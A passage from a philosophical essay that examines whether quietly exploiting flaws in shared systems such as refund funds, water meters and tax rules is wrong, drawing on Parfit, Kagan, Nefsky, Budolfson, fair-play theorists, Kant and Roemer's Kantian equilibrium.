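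In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit took a position between Sidgwick's and Nagel's. He held that people have both self-interested and impartial reasons, that these can be compared only roughly, and that people often have sufficient reason to follow either. On this view, unlike Sidgwick's, it matters how much is at stake on each side. In the refund scheme, a finder who would otherwise have abstained gives up 20 by reporting the fault and spares the other members an expected loss of 2,000. It would be odd to say that her reasons to stay silent are as good as her reasons to speak. If she would otherwise have exploited the fault, reporting it costs her 620 and spares them 2,900, and it is less clear on Parfit's view that reason requires her to report.

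## Is exploiting wrong when the harm to each person is too small to notice?

Even if exploiting a flaw serves the finder's interests, it may still be wrong. Her most obvious defence is that nobody will feel it:

1. My use of the flaw harms nobody noticeably.
2. An act that harms nobody noticeably is not wrong on account of its effects.
3. Therefore, my use is not wrong on account of its effects.

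The conclusion follows from the premises, but the use could still be wrong for another reason, such as unfairness to the people who keep the system going. Philosophers discuss a similar defence as the inefficacy argument. *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms* (Gunnemyr, 2021) examines a version in which one act of a harmful kind makes no difference to the outcome, so the outcome gives nobody a reason to refrain from the act.

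Harm can go unnoticed because many people share it, as when each member of the refund scheme loses 0.09. It can also go unnoticed because it is unlikely, so that exploiting the flaw nearly always causes no harm but very occasionally causes a great deal.

### Losses that many people share

Parfit rejected the premise that unnoticeable harms cannot make an act wrong. In a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* called "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", he argued that people go wrong when they

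- treat each person's share of what a group does as the effect of her own act;
- look only at the effects of single acts, and overlook what several acts do together;
- ignore very small chances;
- ignore very small effects on very large numbers of people;
- ignore effects that nobody can perceive.

The finder's critics, more than the finder, are likely to make the mistake of dividing the total harm equally among the people who caused it. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, adapts an example of Parfit's in which five people save 25 lives although four could have done it. If each takes credit for five lives, he will think it better to stay than to leave and save someone else who would otherwise die. Likewise, if 100 people exploit a flaw and together do 90,000 worth of damage, it does not follow that each did 900 of it.

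The defence relies on ignoring small and imperceptible effects. Parfit challenged this with the case of a thousand torturers who each used to have one victim. Each torturer turned a switch a thousand times, and no single turn made the pain perceptibly worse, but by the end the victim was in agony. Now each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once for each of the thousand victims. The victims suffer exactly as before, yet no torturer makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse. If unnoticeable harm could never make an act wrong, the effects of what each torturer does would no longer make it wrong.

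Parfit offered two explanations of why the torturers still act wrongly. Pain may get worse even when the victim cannot tell that it has. Alternatively, each torturer may harm nobody by himself but still act wrongly because his act belongs to a set of acts that together cause severe pain. The second explanation applies when hundreds of people are exploiting a flaw, but not when the finder is the only person using it, because her act then belongs to no such set.

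Parfit also imagined a day when only one torturer comes to work and the victims are already in severe pain from natural causes. He presses his button, and their pain becomes imperceptibly worse. Most people will still condemn him, but perhaps because he is trying to hurt people. Someone who exploits a flaw is not trying to hurt anyone, so whether she acts wrongly depends on whether very small losses are real losses.

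When exploiting a system takes a small sum of money from each of many people, the losses still seem to add up to real harm. Suppose that nobody cares about any sum smaller than 9, and that 10,000 people each lose 0.09. Most will still buy everything they would have bought, but about one in a hundred will fall just short of something worth 9 to them. That makes about 100 losses of 9, or 900 in all. Sharing a loss can reduce the harm, since 900 may be a month's rent to one person, and this is why people buy insurance. But sharing it doesn't eliminate the harm. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, raises the same issue about the Chernobyl explosion and the Bhopal gas leak, which caused deaths and illnesses and also, allegedly, slight harm that large numbers of people could not perceive.

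Pain is a harder case than money. Kagan accepts that some harms may be imperceptible but doubts that pain can be among them, because what is bad about pain is how it feels. He argues that a person cannot go from comfort to agony through a series of steps if no step changes how he feels. In his version, a thousand people each control one switch on a machine that causes a victim pain, and someone asks the victim at every stage whether he is in pain. With no switches on, he says no. If the first switch makes no difference to how he feels, he must say no again, and if the same is true of every switch, he must still say no when all thousand are on. But by then he is in agony, so at least one switch must have changed how he feels. The change may be too slight to detect by comparing two neighbouring stages, though the victim might detect it by comparing each of them with a stage where he felt nothing.

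If Kagan is right, harms of this kind are a matter of chance, because some switches make things worse and nobody knows in advance which. Nefsky (2016) argues in *The Problem of Collective Impact* that, on the contrary, a single act sometimes has no chance of making a difference. One reason is that the boundary between harmless and harmful may be vague. *Difference‐Making Under Metaphysical Indeterminacy* claims that there may be no fact about whether a given total is harmful, or about whether one more contribution plays any causal role. Kagan seems to have shown that the victim's answers must change somewhere, but it is less clear that the change must be a definite amount of extra pain. The dispute matters less for flaws in payment systems, where a sum of money is either missing or not.

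### A small chance of a large loss

Suppose a town rations water during a drought, and one household discovers that the meters record nothing between midnight and one o'clock. Watering the garden in that hour is worth 50 to the household, and the reservoir can usually spare the water. But after every thousandth such use, the town has to spend 200,000 on bringing in tankers. The household can truthfully say that its own use will almost certainly harm nobody.

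Kagan's reply is to multiply the loss by its probability. If one use in every 1,000 triggers a loss of 200,000, each use costs 200 in expectation, which is four times what the household gains. More generally, if *n* uses bring a total benefit of *g* and one of them triggers a total loss of *B*, each use has an expected value of

(*g* − *B*) / *n*.

In the town, a thousand uses bring total benefits of 50,000 and a loss of 200,000, so each use has an expected value of −150. Whenever the uses together do more harm than good, *B* is larger than *g* and the expected value of each use is negative. A user who ignores the risk makes the mistake about small chances that Parfit described.

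Kagan's own example is a butcher who orders another 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. A shopper has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 birds, so buying one chicken leads, in expectation, to the raising and slaughter of one chicken. The shopper doesn't need to know the size of the order because, as *Consequentialism and Individual Impact* (2011) summarises the point, a 1/*N* chance of causing *N* deaths is one expected death whatever *N* is. Similarly, if the town needed tankers only after every 2,000 uses, but they cost 400,000, the expected cost of a use would still be 200.

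This assumes that the user has no information about how close the system is to its next threshold. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that people often do have such information, and that it can make the true chance of triggering the threshold far smaller than 1 in *n*. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of each month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. A customer who knows that sales never come near 18,000 can tell that the chance of causing Richard to print 5,000 more shirts is far smaller than the 1 in 5,000 that Kagan's method might suggest.

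If sales follow a bell curve around 15,000 and stay within Richard's usual range in about 95% of months, the chance that one purchase takes the total from 18,000 to 18,001 is about 1 in 80 billion. The expected effect of buying a shirt is then less than a ten-millionth of a shirt. Real sales don't follow a bell curve exactly, but the expected effect would have to be millions of times larger to reach one shirt.

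Budolfson thinks that meat supply chains contain similar slack, because shops and wholesalers never sell all their stock, and farmers decide how many animals to raise mainly for other reasons. If the town's reservoir has a comparable reserve, the chance that one use triggers the loss might be 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000. The expected loss would then fall from 200 to 2, which would make watering the garden worthwhile.

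| What the household knows | Chance of triggering the loss | Expected cost | Expected value of one use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the reserve | 1 in 1,000 | 200 | −150 |
| The reserve is probably ample | 1 in 100,000 | 2 | +48 |
| The reserve is nearly exhausted | 1 in 100 | 2,000 | −1,950 |

The last row also follows from Budolfson's argument. If the probability depends on the distance to the threshold, a use close to the threshold is much worse than average.

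The household should put the chance at 1 in 100,000 if it is 99% sure that the reserve is ample and thinks the ordinary 1 in 1,000 applies otherwise. Each percentage point of doubt adds 2 to the expected cost, so the use is worthwhile only if the household is more than 75% sure. That standard is modest, but someone exploiting a hidden flaw may not meet it. Unlike Richard's customer, who knows Richard's sales history, the household cannot look up how many neighbours have discovered the same fault, because they are all keeping quiet about it.

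Slack also protects only against losses that a threshold triggers. A false refund takes money out of a fund at once, however large its reserves. Budolfson's electricity example is weaker for a similar reason. He says one household's lights have essentially no expected effect on power production, because the change is lost when the companies add up their readings. But the energy for the lights has to come from somewhere, even if the readings don't show it.

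Budolfson mentions an awkward consequence of judging acts purely by their effects. Farmers could breed more animals and waste more meat until no single purchase influenced production, and buying the meat would then be unobjectionable because the farmers had behaved worse. In a shared fund or reservoir, good management has the same result. The more carefully the managers hold reserves, the weaker the objection, on this view, to a single person who draws on them without permission.

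### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky accepts that a single act may have a negligible chance of changing the outcome, or none, but she denies that this makes the act useless. In her view, people can help to bring about an outcome even if it would have happened without them. Many voters already think this way, believing that their vote contributes to a candidate's victory even though they don't expect it to decide the election.

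*Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (Nefsky 2023) illustrates the problem with another of Parfit's cases. Ten thousand people each have a pint of water to add to a cart for ten thousand thirsty men in the desert. One pint gives each man an extra ten-thousandth of a pint, which is too little for him to feel. Nefsky wants to explain why each person still has a reason to add their pint, and she doesn't think it is enough to say that they would be taking part in a good project. If the pint were useless, adding it would not count as doing their part. If the point were only to express solidarity, they could hold up a banner and keep their water.

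Nefsky therefore needs a way to distinguish contributions that help from those that are superfluous. Roughly, her test is that an act can help if, when the person acts, the outcome might still fail to come about partly because too few people act in that way. Adding a pint can help if the cart may end up with too little water to relieve the men's thirst, but it is superfluous if the cart is already certain to carry enough.

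By this test, if a system might fail because too few people leave a flaw alone, each person who leaves it alone helps to preserve the system. She therefore has a reason to do so, even if her restraint almost certainly changes nothing. This reasoning fits a tax system or a fishery that many people are tempted to exploit. It doesn't extend to a flaw that only one person knows about and that cannot cause a collapse, because exploiting that flaw doesn't endanger the system.

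In *What Is the Point of Helping?*, Fanciullo doubts that Nefsky's account solves the problem. If things will turn out the same whether or not someone helps, a person who cares only about how they turn out can still ask why she should help. Nefsky can answer that this person doesn't yet know that they will turn out the same. But then the reason to help seems to come from her uncertainty, which expected value already takes into account.

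Nefsky also argues that the resulting obligation is imperfect. Someone concerned about climate change must avoid driving and flying enough of the time, but not every time. This is plausible for driving but much less so for exploiting flaws, because Hume's knave, who cheats only now and then, could claim to meet an imperfect obligation in full. To condemn him, Nefsky would need a further reason why particular exceptions are wrong.

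### A single safe use

Now suppose the household knows its water use is harmless because the town will replace the meters tomorrow, nobody else has found the fault, and the reservoir is full. Act consequentialism, which judges each act by its own results, has no objection to watering the garden. Kagan accepts this. In his example, a group called the New Haven Friends of Chicken Consumption proves to a shopper that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens today and that the butcher reorders only when sales reach a multiple of 25. A 67th purchase won't affect the order, so its expected value is positive and the consequentialist cannot condemn it, unless it encourages other people to eat chicken.

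The same reasoning can justify many uses that are jointly harmful. Imagine that 1,999 households in the town water their gardens, each knowing how many others are doing so, and that the town has had to bring in tankers once. If any one of these households had refrained, the town would still have needed the tankers, so each gained 50 and made no difference to anyone else. The households that refrained were also right to do so, because one more use would have triggered another loss of 200,000. Judged by the results of its own choice, each household did the best it could, but together they are 100,050 worse off than if nobody had used the fault.

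Act consequentialism doesn't require this outcome. It would equally approve of exactly 999 uses, which bring benefits of 49,950 and trigger nothing. Parfit discusses a smaller coordination problem of this kind and calls the theory indeterminate because it can fail to direct people towards the best outcome, though it doesn't direct them away from it. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) argues that there is no problem if the others are determined to do harm whatever one person does, since refusing would achieve nothing and the others are at fault. The essay limits the objection to cases, like that of the 1,999 households, where the people who cause the harm are all successfully following the theory.

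Rule consequentialism avoids the difficulty because it judges an act by the rules that would have the best results if everyone followed them. If all 10,000 households used the fault once, they would gain 500,000 and cause losses of 2,000,000. A rule against using it is better than a rule allowing it, so watering the garden is wrong even if only one household does it.

The standard complaint against rule consequentialism is that it forbids an act that does no harm. J. J. C. Smart called such obedience rule worship, because someone who follows rules for the sake of good results seems to have no reason to follow them when breaking them would have better results. The rule consequentialist might answer by adding an exception for uses that the user knows are harmless. If people applied the exception perfectly in cases like this one, the theory would give the same verdict as act consequentialism.

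A more promising answer is that people would apply the exception badly. Suppose a mistaken use does the average expected harm of 200. If a fraction *e* of the people who rely on the exception are mistaken, the average value of their uses is 50 − 200*e*, so a complete ban is better whenever more than a quarter of them are mistaken. That many might well be, because people who want the water will tend to overestimate the reserve, and if the exception were known, more people would use the water and shrink the reserve they were relying on.

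This is a good argument for teaching and enforcing a strict rule, but a weaker one for the claim that the household acts wrongly when it knows that the use is safe. Parfit found a similar gap in Gauthier's theory, between a rational disposition and the acts that flow from it. Nefsky gives another reason for doubt. If everyone in her city walked down her quiet street at once, there might be a deadly crush, but she has no reason to avoid the street, because nobody expects that to happen. A rule consequentialist can allow her to walk there, because a rule against walking down quiet streets would be pointless. But the rule consequentialist then has to decide how much of a person's actual situation the rules may include, and the more they include, the less they differ from a calculation about the single act.

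Under rule consequentialism, the finder's use is wrong because of what would follow if people generally accepted a rule allowing it. This is also compatible with her defence, which concludes only that her use is not wrong on account of *its* effects. Someone who thinks that only the effects of the act itself matter will find the rule's effects irrelevant, and for a use that is verifiably safe, the defence seems to succeed on its own terms. But most finders can't verify that their use is safe, particularly if the flaw will stay open and other people may find it.

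### When the user gains more than everyone else loses

Exploiting a system can also raise total utility even when it causes real losses. Suppose a market gardener will lose a crop worth 5,000 unless she draws extra water at night. Pumping it costs the town 900, or 0.09 for each of its 10,000 households. If a unit of money is worth the same to everyone, taking the water leaves the town as a whole 4,100 better off. Act consequentialism then requires her to take it, unless another option would do better.

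The gardener may well have a better option. Kagan points out that a consequentialist who condemns an act assumes the agent could have done something with better results. If the gardener asks for an emergency allowance and the town grants it, the crop survives on the same amount of water, and the managers know how much they have left. Taking the water in secret would then be the worse act. If the town would refuse, or would take a month to decide, act consequentialism favours taking the water in secret.

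Asking what would happen if everyone did the same does not change the result here. If 100 gardeners each drew the water, they would save crops worth 500,000 at a cost of 90,000, and each household would lose 9. With 1,000 gardeners, the net gain would be 4.1 million and each household would lose 90. A rule consequentialist would therefore support a rule that gave gardeners the water. But a loss of 90 would be noticeable, and the 9,000 households with no crops would bear it entirely for other people's benefit.

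The calculation also depends on the person who profits estimating the harm honestly. The gardener knows what her crop is worth, but she has to guess what the water is worth to 10,000 other households, some of which may also be short of it. If they lose more than 0.50 each on average, her use lowers total utility, even though most of them would not notice a loss of 0.50.

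## Is it unfair to exploit a system that others keep working?

The household that waters its garden when it knows the reservoir is full causes no loss, but its neighbours may still feel that it has cheated. They kept to the ration, the reservoir is full partly because they did, and one household took water that everyone else left alone. Their complaint is about fairness, and it doesn't require anyone to be worse off.

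### The principle of fair play

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart turned this complaint into a principle in 1955. He argued that when people run a joint enterprise under rules that restrict their liberty, those who have accepted the restrictions have a right to similar restraint from those who have benefited. The duty is to the other participants, who are the ones entitled to complain if someone breaks it.

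John Rawls gave a fuller version in 1964, which Simmons, in *The Principle of Fair Play*, quotes and examines. Rawls supposes that

- the scheme is just and benefits everyone in it;
- it yields its benefits only if everyone, or nearly everyone, cooperates;
- cooperating involves some sacrifice, or at least some loss of liberty;
- a person who doesn't cooperate can still share in the benefits as long as the others do.

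Anyone who has accepted the benefits of such a scheme has a duty to do their part. By this principle, the household acts wrongly even on a night when its watering is safe, because it benefits from a supply that its neighbours protect by limiting their use, but does not limit its own.

Simmons would drop the condition that the benefit must depend on nearly everyone's cooperation. He imagines a community that bans watering lawns in the evening to keep up the water pressure, although the pressure would hold even if half the members watered. The ban is inefficient, but he thinks breaking it is no more justified than it would be if a few violations made the pressure fall. M. B. E. Smith had argued that failing to cooperate is unfair only if it deprives someone else of benefits. Simmons replies that a participant who fails to cooperate takes advantage of people who act in good faith, whether or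 not they lose anything.

The spare water may explain why this seems right. If half the households can safely water each evening, the obvious arrangement is to take turns. With 10,000 households and a benefit of 50 from each watering, taking turns would be worth 250,000 to the town every evening. A household that waters in secret takes 50 of this and leaves the others under a ban it knows is stricter than necessary.

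Simmons also questions Rawls's demand that the scheme be just. Even members of a criminal conspiracy seem to owe one another a fair share of the work. If the demand is meant to spare people from supporting a scheme that treats them badly, it excuses only those people, and perhaps only in part. Simmons suggests that each person's share of the burdens should match the share of the benefits they are allotted. A member overcharged 50 by the refund scheme might therefore feel entitled to recover 50, but the overcharge gives her no claim to the other 550 she would get from the fault.

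The refund fault is a harder case for the principle in one respect. The other members have never heard of the fault, so they haven't given up any chance to exploit it, and the finder pays the same contributions as they do. She could say that she hasn't refused any restriction they have accepted.

The complaint must rest on a more general restriction that the other members accept. They pay in and claim only what the fund owes them, even when a small false claim would probably succeed, and she no longer does the same. She may object that no rule mentions the fault. Hart tied the duty to the rules of the enterprise, but Simmons sees no good reason to, since a scheme can divide its burdens fairly without specifying each person's part. The complaint is still weaker than it would be if the other members knew about the fault and had all agreed not to exploit it.

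### Benefits that nobody asked for

Robert Nozick attacked Hart's principle in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In one of his examples, some enthusiasts set up a public address system to entertain the neighbourhood and then demand that everyone take a turn as disc jockey. In another, a gang throws books into people's houses and demands payment. The recipients have benefited if they like the music or the books, but it seems absurd that they should owe anything. Nozick thought the people making these demands were the ones acting unfairly.

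Rawls's version avoids these examples because it covers only people who have accepted the benefits. Simmons describes a mad doctor who kidnaps a man and forcibly injects him with a drug that makes him cleverer and stronger. The man has received a benefit but has not accepted it. To accept a benefit, Simmons says, a person must have wanted it, made some effort to get it, or at least not tried to avoid it.

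A member of the refund scheme accepted its benefits by choosing to join. An outsider who breaks into the fund's computers and files a false claim did not join, but he made an effort to get money that is there only because other people paid it in. It would be strange if he could defend himself by saying that he never accepted any benefit from them.

Taxes are harder to justify this way, because people receive national defence and public order whether they want them or not. For that reason, Rawls stopped using the principle to explain the duty to obey the state. Other philosophers, including Richard Arneson, reply that acceptance isn't always necessary. Suppose tigers threaten a village and the villagers propose to collect wood for a fence. The fence would make everyone in the village safer whether they wanted it or not, yet a villager who refuses to help seems to act unfairly. The Stanford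 Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, unlike the broadcasts, the fence is clearly worth the work for each villager, the work and benefits are shared fairly, and the villagers couldn't build it so as to protect only those who wanted it.

George Klosko and others have used this reply to revive Hart's project of basing political obligation on fairness. On their view, someone who exploits a tax loophole may act unfairly even though she never asked for what the taxes fund. The argument is less secure than the one about voluntary schemes, because people disagree about which public goods are worth having, and it isn't obvious that every citizen gains on balance. The unfairness also doesn't imply that the villagers may force anyone to help with the fence.

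Nozick's examples are also of limited help to the finder of a flaw because, in each of them, people demand that someone give up time or money. A neighbour may be within his rights to refuse to be a disc jockey, but his refusal wouldn't entitle him to take the loudspeakers. The finder is taking money out, rather than refusing to pay for something she never wanted, and the other members ask only that she leave it where it is.

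### Contributing and holding back

This difference matches one that the philosopher Garrett Cullity draws in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on free riding. In resource-contribution cases, people give up something of their own to produce a good, as when they volunteer for military service. In constraint cases, they refrain from doing something that would cause damage if many people did it, as when they limit pollution.

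Exploiting a flaw usually means taking too much from a shared scheme rather than contributing too little. A member who claims false refunds still pays her contributions, and she would do the scheme no harm if she didn't claim the refunds. Some flaws, such as tax loopholes, do let people contribute less than their share. Underpaying by 600 costs the other taxpayers as much as claiming a false refund of 600. But someone who underpays can say that she couldn't afford to contribute, or that nobody should make her pay for a good she didn't choose. Neither excuse justifies taking what others have contributed.

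Cullity's account of the wrong applies to both kinds. He starts with goods that one person can enjoy without leaving less for anyone else. A flaw in a streaming service might let someone watch its films for free without making the picture any worse for subscribers. If this is wrong, it can't be because it harms them. Cullity considers the reply that free riding carries some expected harm, since the remaining contributors have to share the cost. But in a large group the expected harm is tiny, and many innocent acts also carry a tiny expected harm, so that can't be enough to make an act wrong.

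He thinks the better answer is unfairness. The free rider has claimed "a privilege that you rely on others' not taking". Someone who watches films for free relies on subscribers to pay for them, and would object if they all did the same. If this criticism is sound, then welfarism, the view that only effects on people's welfare make acts right or wrong, must be false. A welfarist can answer that people learned to resent free riders because free riding usually does harm, and still resent them when it doesn't. That could explain why the household's neighbours are angry, but it doesn't show that they are mistaken.

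On Cullity's account, the criticism doesn't apply if nobody is holding back. If everyone exploits a shared resource until it collapses, none of them relies on the others' restraint, and he accepts that they might cause a catastrophe without any of them wronging another. He thinks real cases are seldom like this, because the damage takes time. If, as the popular story has it, the Easter Islanders destroyed their own civilization by using up its resources, the last generation could complain that earlier ones had taken more than their fair share. People who join a fund after its older members have drained it could make the same complaint.

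### Kant's test

Immanuel Kant turned a similar thought into a test. Under this test, a person should act only on a maxim that she could at the same time will to be a universal law. A maxim is the plan she acts on, including her purpose. In Kant's example, a man who needs money plans to borrow it by falsely promising to pay it back. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises.

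Kant says that the man's plan would involve a contradiction if it were made universal, but philosophers disagree about what kind. Korsgaard (1985), in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, compares three answers. The first is that the act would become inconceivable, because promises to repay would no longer exist. The second is that the plan would conflict with the natural purpose of promising. The third, which Korsgaard prefers, is that the contradiction is practical. The man wants the money, but his method would not get it for him if everyone used it, so by willing that everyone use it, he would also will the conditions that defeat his purpose.

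On this reading, the test rules out acts that work only because they are exceptional. Korsgaard says that it reveals unfairness, deception and cheating, and gives the example of an entrance examination. If every candidate cheated, incompetent people would get in, and the school would stop using examinations to choose its students. The cheat uses the honest candidates as mere means, in the sense that their honesty makes cheating worthwhile, just as other people's honesty makes a false promise believable.

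The ordinary refund fault fails the test because, if every member used it, each would lose 300 overall instead of gaining. The managers would probably change the procedure long before that happened.

Hegel objected that Kant had found no real contradiction. If everyone kept money that others had deposited with them, there would soon be no deposits, but a world without deposits is not contradictory. Someone who exploits a fund could say the same about a world without funds. Korsgaard answers that the person who plans to misuse a deposit does want deposits to exist, because he intends to use one. The member who draws false refunds also needs the fund to exist.

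F. H. Bradley raised the opposite worry, that the test forbids too much. If everyone helped the poor, there would be no poor left to help, so helping them seems to fail the test as well. But a person who helps the poor wants to relieve their poverty, and a world without poverty gives her what she wants. Likewise, if everyone reported the flaws they found, eventually few would be left to report, which would suit anyone who wanted to keep the system safe.

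### A flaw that only one person can use

Suppose a clerk mistyped one member's record years ago. The error lets her draw 600 a year, and no other member could ever draw anything because of it. If her maxim is to use an error that affects only her own record, universal use would change nothing, because only she is in a position to follow it and the fund would go on paying her. Her act passes Korsgaard's test, though it takes as much from the other members as exploiting the ordinary fault would.

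One response is that she has described her plan too narrowly. If the maxim is to take whatever a fund pays out by mistake, many people could act on it, each using a different mistake. Funds would then have to close or check every payment, and the method would stop working. So the result of the test depends on how she describes her plan, and she has an interest in choosing a description that passes.

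The problem also arises with a fault that anyone could use. A member born on 29 February might adopt the maxim that she will exploit the fault if she was born on that date. About seven of the 10,000 members would have that birthday. If all seven drew the money, each would still be more than 599 better off, and the managers might never notice. It seems that anyone can make a maxim specific enough to work when everyone follows it.

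Korsgaard gives a partial answer when she discusses another philosopher's example of a woman whose rule is to kill any baby of hers that weighs less than six pounds. Korsgaard says this isn't a properly formed maxim, because a baby's weight is not by itself even an apparent reason for killing it. The maxim has to include the person's reasons, because those are what is being tested. Likewise, a birthday is no reason to take money from a fund. The member born on 29 February has as her reasons that she wants 600 and thinks she can get it safely, and a maxim that includes those reasons will apply to other members too.

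This answer works less clearly for the mistyped record. The member could say that she uses the error only because nobody else can, since she would never risk bringing down the fund. To find out whether that is true, she could ask herself what she would do if she learned that 50 other records contained the same error. If she would keep drawing the money, the uniqueness of her record was never part of her reason, and she has to test the broader maxim. If she would stop, the narrow maxim is hers and passes the test.

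Korsgaard admits that the test has limits of this kind. Killing for revenge succeeds however many people do it, so she doubts that the test can show why it is wrong. She turns instead to Kant's Formula of Humanity, which forbids treating people merely as means. That principle also looks more promising for the mistyped record. The other members pay into the fund to protect one another, and the finder uses their money for a purpose they have not agreed to and that she has to hide from them.

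### Kantian equilibrium

The economist John Roemer has built a similar idea into game theory. In a Kantian equilibrium, as Roemer (2010) defines it in *Kantian Equilibrium*, no player would like all the players to change their contributions by the same factor. Players looking for a Nash equilibrium ask what would happen if they alone changed what they do, whereas Roemer's players ask what would happen if everyone changed together. If *x* is the list of everyone's actions and *U*ᵢ is player *i*'s payoff, the condition is that

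*U*ᵢ(*x*) ≥ *U*ᵢ(*ax*) for every player *i* and every factor *a* ≥ 0.

Suppose two people, Ann and Ben, fish the same lake. Every hour of fishing by either of them leaves fewer fish for both, so an hour brings a profit of 12 minus the total number of hours they fish that day. If Ann fishes *x*₁ hours and Ben *x*₂, Ann's profit is

*x*₁(12 − *x*₁ − *x*₂).

If Ben fishes 4 hours, Ann earns *x*₁(8 − *x*₁), which is highest when she also fishes 4. The same is true for Ben, so 4 hours each is the Nash equilibrium, and each earns 16. But if both fished 3 hours, each would earn 18.

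| Hours each | Profit per hour | Profit each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | 6 | 18 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 |

At 3 hours each, neither Ann nor Ben would like them both to fish more or both to fish less, so this is a Kantian equilibrium. Sloev and Lianos (2026) set out the calculus behind this in *The Full Pareto Frontier as Kantian Equilibria*. If Ann's and Ben's hours rise by the same small proportion, the effects of the two rises on Ann must add up to zero. At 3 hours each, Ann's profit rises at a rate of 3 for each extra hour of her own and falls at a rate of 3 for each extra hour of Ben's, so the two effects cancel. At 4 hours each, the effect of her own extra time is zero, but Ben's extra time still lowers her profit at a rate of 4 an hour, so she would like them both to cut back.

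No pattern of hours other than 3 each could make one of them better off without hurting the other. Roemer (2019) proves this in *A theory of cooperation in games with an application to market socialism* for the version in which everyone takes the same action. Suppose a better pattern had Ann fishing fewer hours than Ben. She would do better still if Ben cut his hours to match hers. She would then prefer those equal hours to 3 each, but the table shows that no equal hours are better for her than 3.

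The agreement is still open to exploitation. If Ben fishes for 3 hours, Ann earns the most by fishing for 4.5. Her profit then rises from 18 to 20.25, while Ben's falls from 18 to 13.5, so he loses twice as much as she gains. Roemer's players resist this temptation without caring about each other's welfare, because each asks only which action would be best for herself if both took it.

An outcome can pass the scaling test and still be unfair. On this lake, any division of 6 hours between Ann and Ben is a Kantian equilibrium. If Ann fishes 5 hours and Ben 1, she earns 30 and he earns 6, yet Ben would lose if they both scaled their hours up or down by the same factor. More generally, Sloev and Lianos prove that in a wide class of games, a planner can turn any efficient outcome in which everyone takes some part into a Kantian equilibrium. The planner does this by setting a minimum level for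 each player and applying the test only to what each does above that level. They conclude that people have to settle fairness separately, when they choose the levels. Requiring Ann and Ben to fish the same number of hours would rule out unequal divisions, but it would assume that equal hours are fair.

How people measure an action therefore matters for much the same reason that the description of a maxim matters in Kant's test. Maniquet notes that Roemer's agents imagine everyone choosing a similar action, and that what counts as similar depends on the context. *Reference-Point Dependence in Multiplicative Kantian Optimization* (Sloev and Lianos, 2026) gives an example in which a Kantian and a selfish player both contribute to a public good. If the Kantian scales total contributions, the selfish player takes advantage of her. If she scales only what each person gives beyond the selfish level,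 she gives nothing extra when her partner gives nothing extra, but two Kantians can still reach the best outcome.

The reason is that zero multiplied by any factor is still zero. This also makes the scaling test less useful to someone who finds a flaw. If nobody else uses the flaw, scaling everyone's use changes only hers, so she is asking the selfish question of how much she would like to take. Her use is still not a Kantian equilibrium, because each of the other members loses 0.09 and would prefer a factor of zero. But she learns this only by asking the question on their behalf, and Roemer's players ask it only for themselves.

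Roemer's simpler question is which action she would like everyone to take. It gives a clearer answer when any member could use the fault. If all the members drew some fraction *f* of the 600, each would lose 300*f*, so even a selfish member would want everyone, herself included, to draw nothing. This is closer to John Stuart Mill's reading of Kant than to Korsgaard's. Mill thought Kant had shown only that nobody would choose the consequences of universal immorality, and Roemer's test is also about which consequences people would choose.

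Roemer thinks it makes sense to reason in this way where people share a common purpose and have grounds to trust one another, though he doesn't claim that it is rational in a single encounter between strangers. His example is recycling, which many people do although nobody checks. The finder can count on the other members to leave the fault alone, because they don't know about it, but if she is selfish she will take advantage of that. The principle of fair play gives her a reason to act as she would like everyone to act, because she already benefits from other members who do so.

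## Does it matter that the rules allow it?

The member who finds the refund fault can also argue that she broke no rule. She filled in the form correctly, and the scheme paid her according to its procedure. People who use tax loopholes say the same, and so could Schneier's hackers, who follow a system's rules but subvert their intent.

### Wording and purpose

On the common view, loopholes exist because rules are hard to write. A legislature tries to put its purpose into words, but the words cover too little or too much. If that purpose gives people their reason to obey the rule, someone who uses a loophole has done much the same as someone who breaks the rule, and the wording doesn't excuse her.

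A rule's wording can differ from its purpose without anyone having made a mistake. Garcia, Chen and Gordon (2014), in *The letter versus the spirit of the law*, give the example of parking bays for disabled drivers. A warden can check a car for a permit far more easily than she can examine the driver, so the rule requires a permit. Whoever wrote it may have foreseen that healthy people would sometimes drive a car with a permit, and decided that preventing this would take too much work. That decision doesn't give those people permission to use the bays, and a disabled driver who finds the last bay taken is no better off if the car in it has a permit.

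The legal scholar Leo Katz calls this account of loopholes the mismatch theory and thinks it is almost surely wrong. In *Why What Everybody Thinks About Loopholes Must Be Wrong*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, he argues that loopholes have a bad name only because people believe this theory. He offers three kinds of case in which people use loopholes that bad drafting doesn't seem to explain.

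One is religion. Jesuits advised a man who wanted to fight a duel to let his opponent know where he would be walking, so that he could fight in self-defence when the opponent attacked. Believers whose religion bans lending at interest have long used a sale instead. A borrower sells a watch for 100 and agrees to buy it back in a year for 110, which costs him the same as a loan at 10%. On the mismatch theory, these people are taking advantage of God's failure to express himself clearly, but Katz says they plainly don't see it that way.

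Another case is resistance to dictators. In the early 1980s, Poles protested against the suppression of the trade union Solidarity by strolling down the main promenade with their hats on backwards during the official news broadcast. A dictatorship isn't bound by the rule of law, so Katz asks why anyone should be able to get round its orders by keeping to their wording.

Katz's last case is deception. He would rather mislead someone than lie to them, and feels better about it afterwards. But no legislature drafted the rule against deception, so he has no badly worded text to exploit.

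These cases count against the mismatch theory as an explanation of why loopholes exist, but they count less against the moral claim that people usually draw from it. A defender of the theory can easily explain why the Poles did nothing wrong. The purpose they defeated was bad, and nobody had a reason to serve it. The government's failure to stop them isn't very puzzling either. Even a dictator has to tell the police whom to arrest, and any order broad enough to cover backward hats would also cover many people who meant nothing by them.

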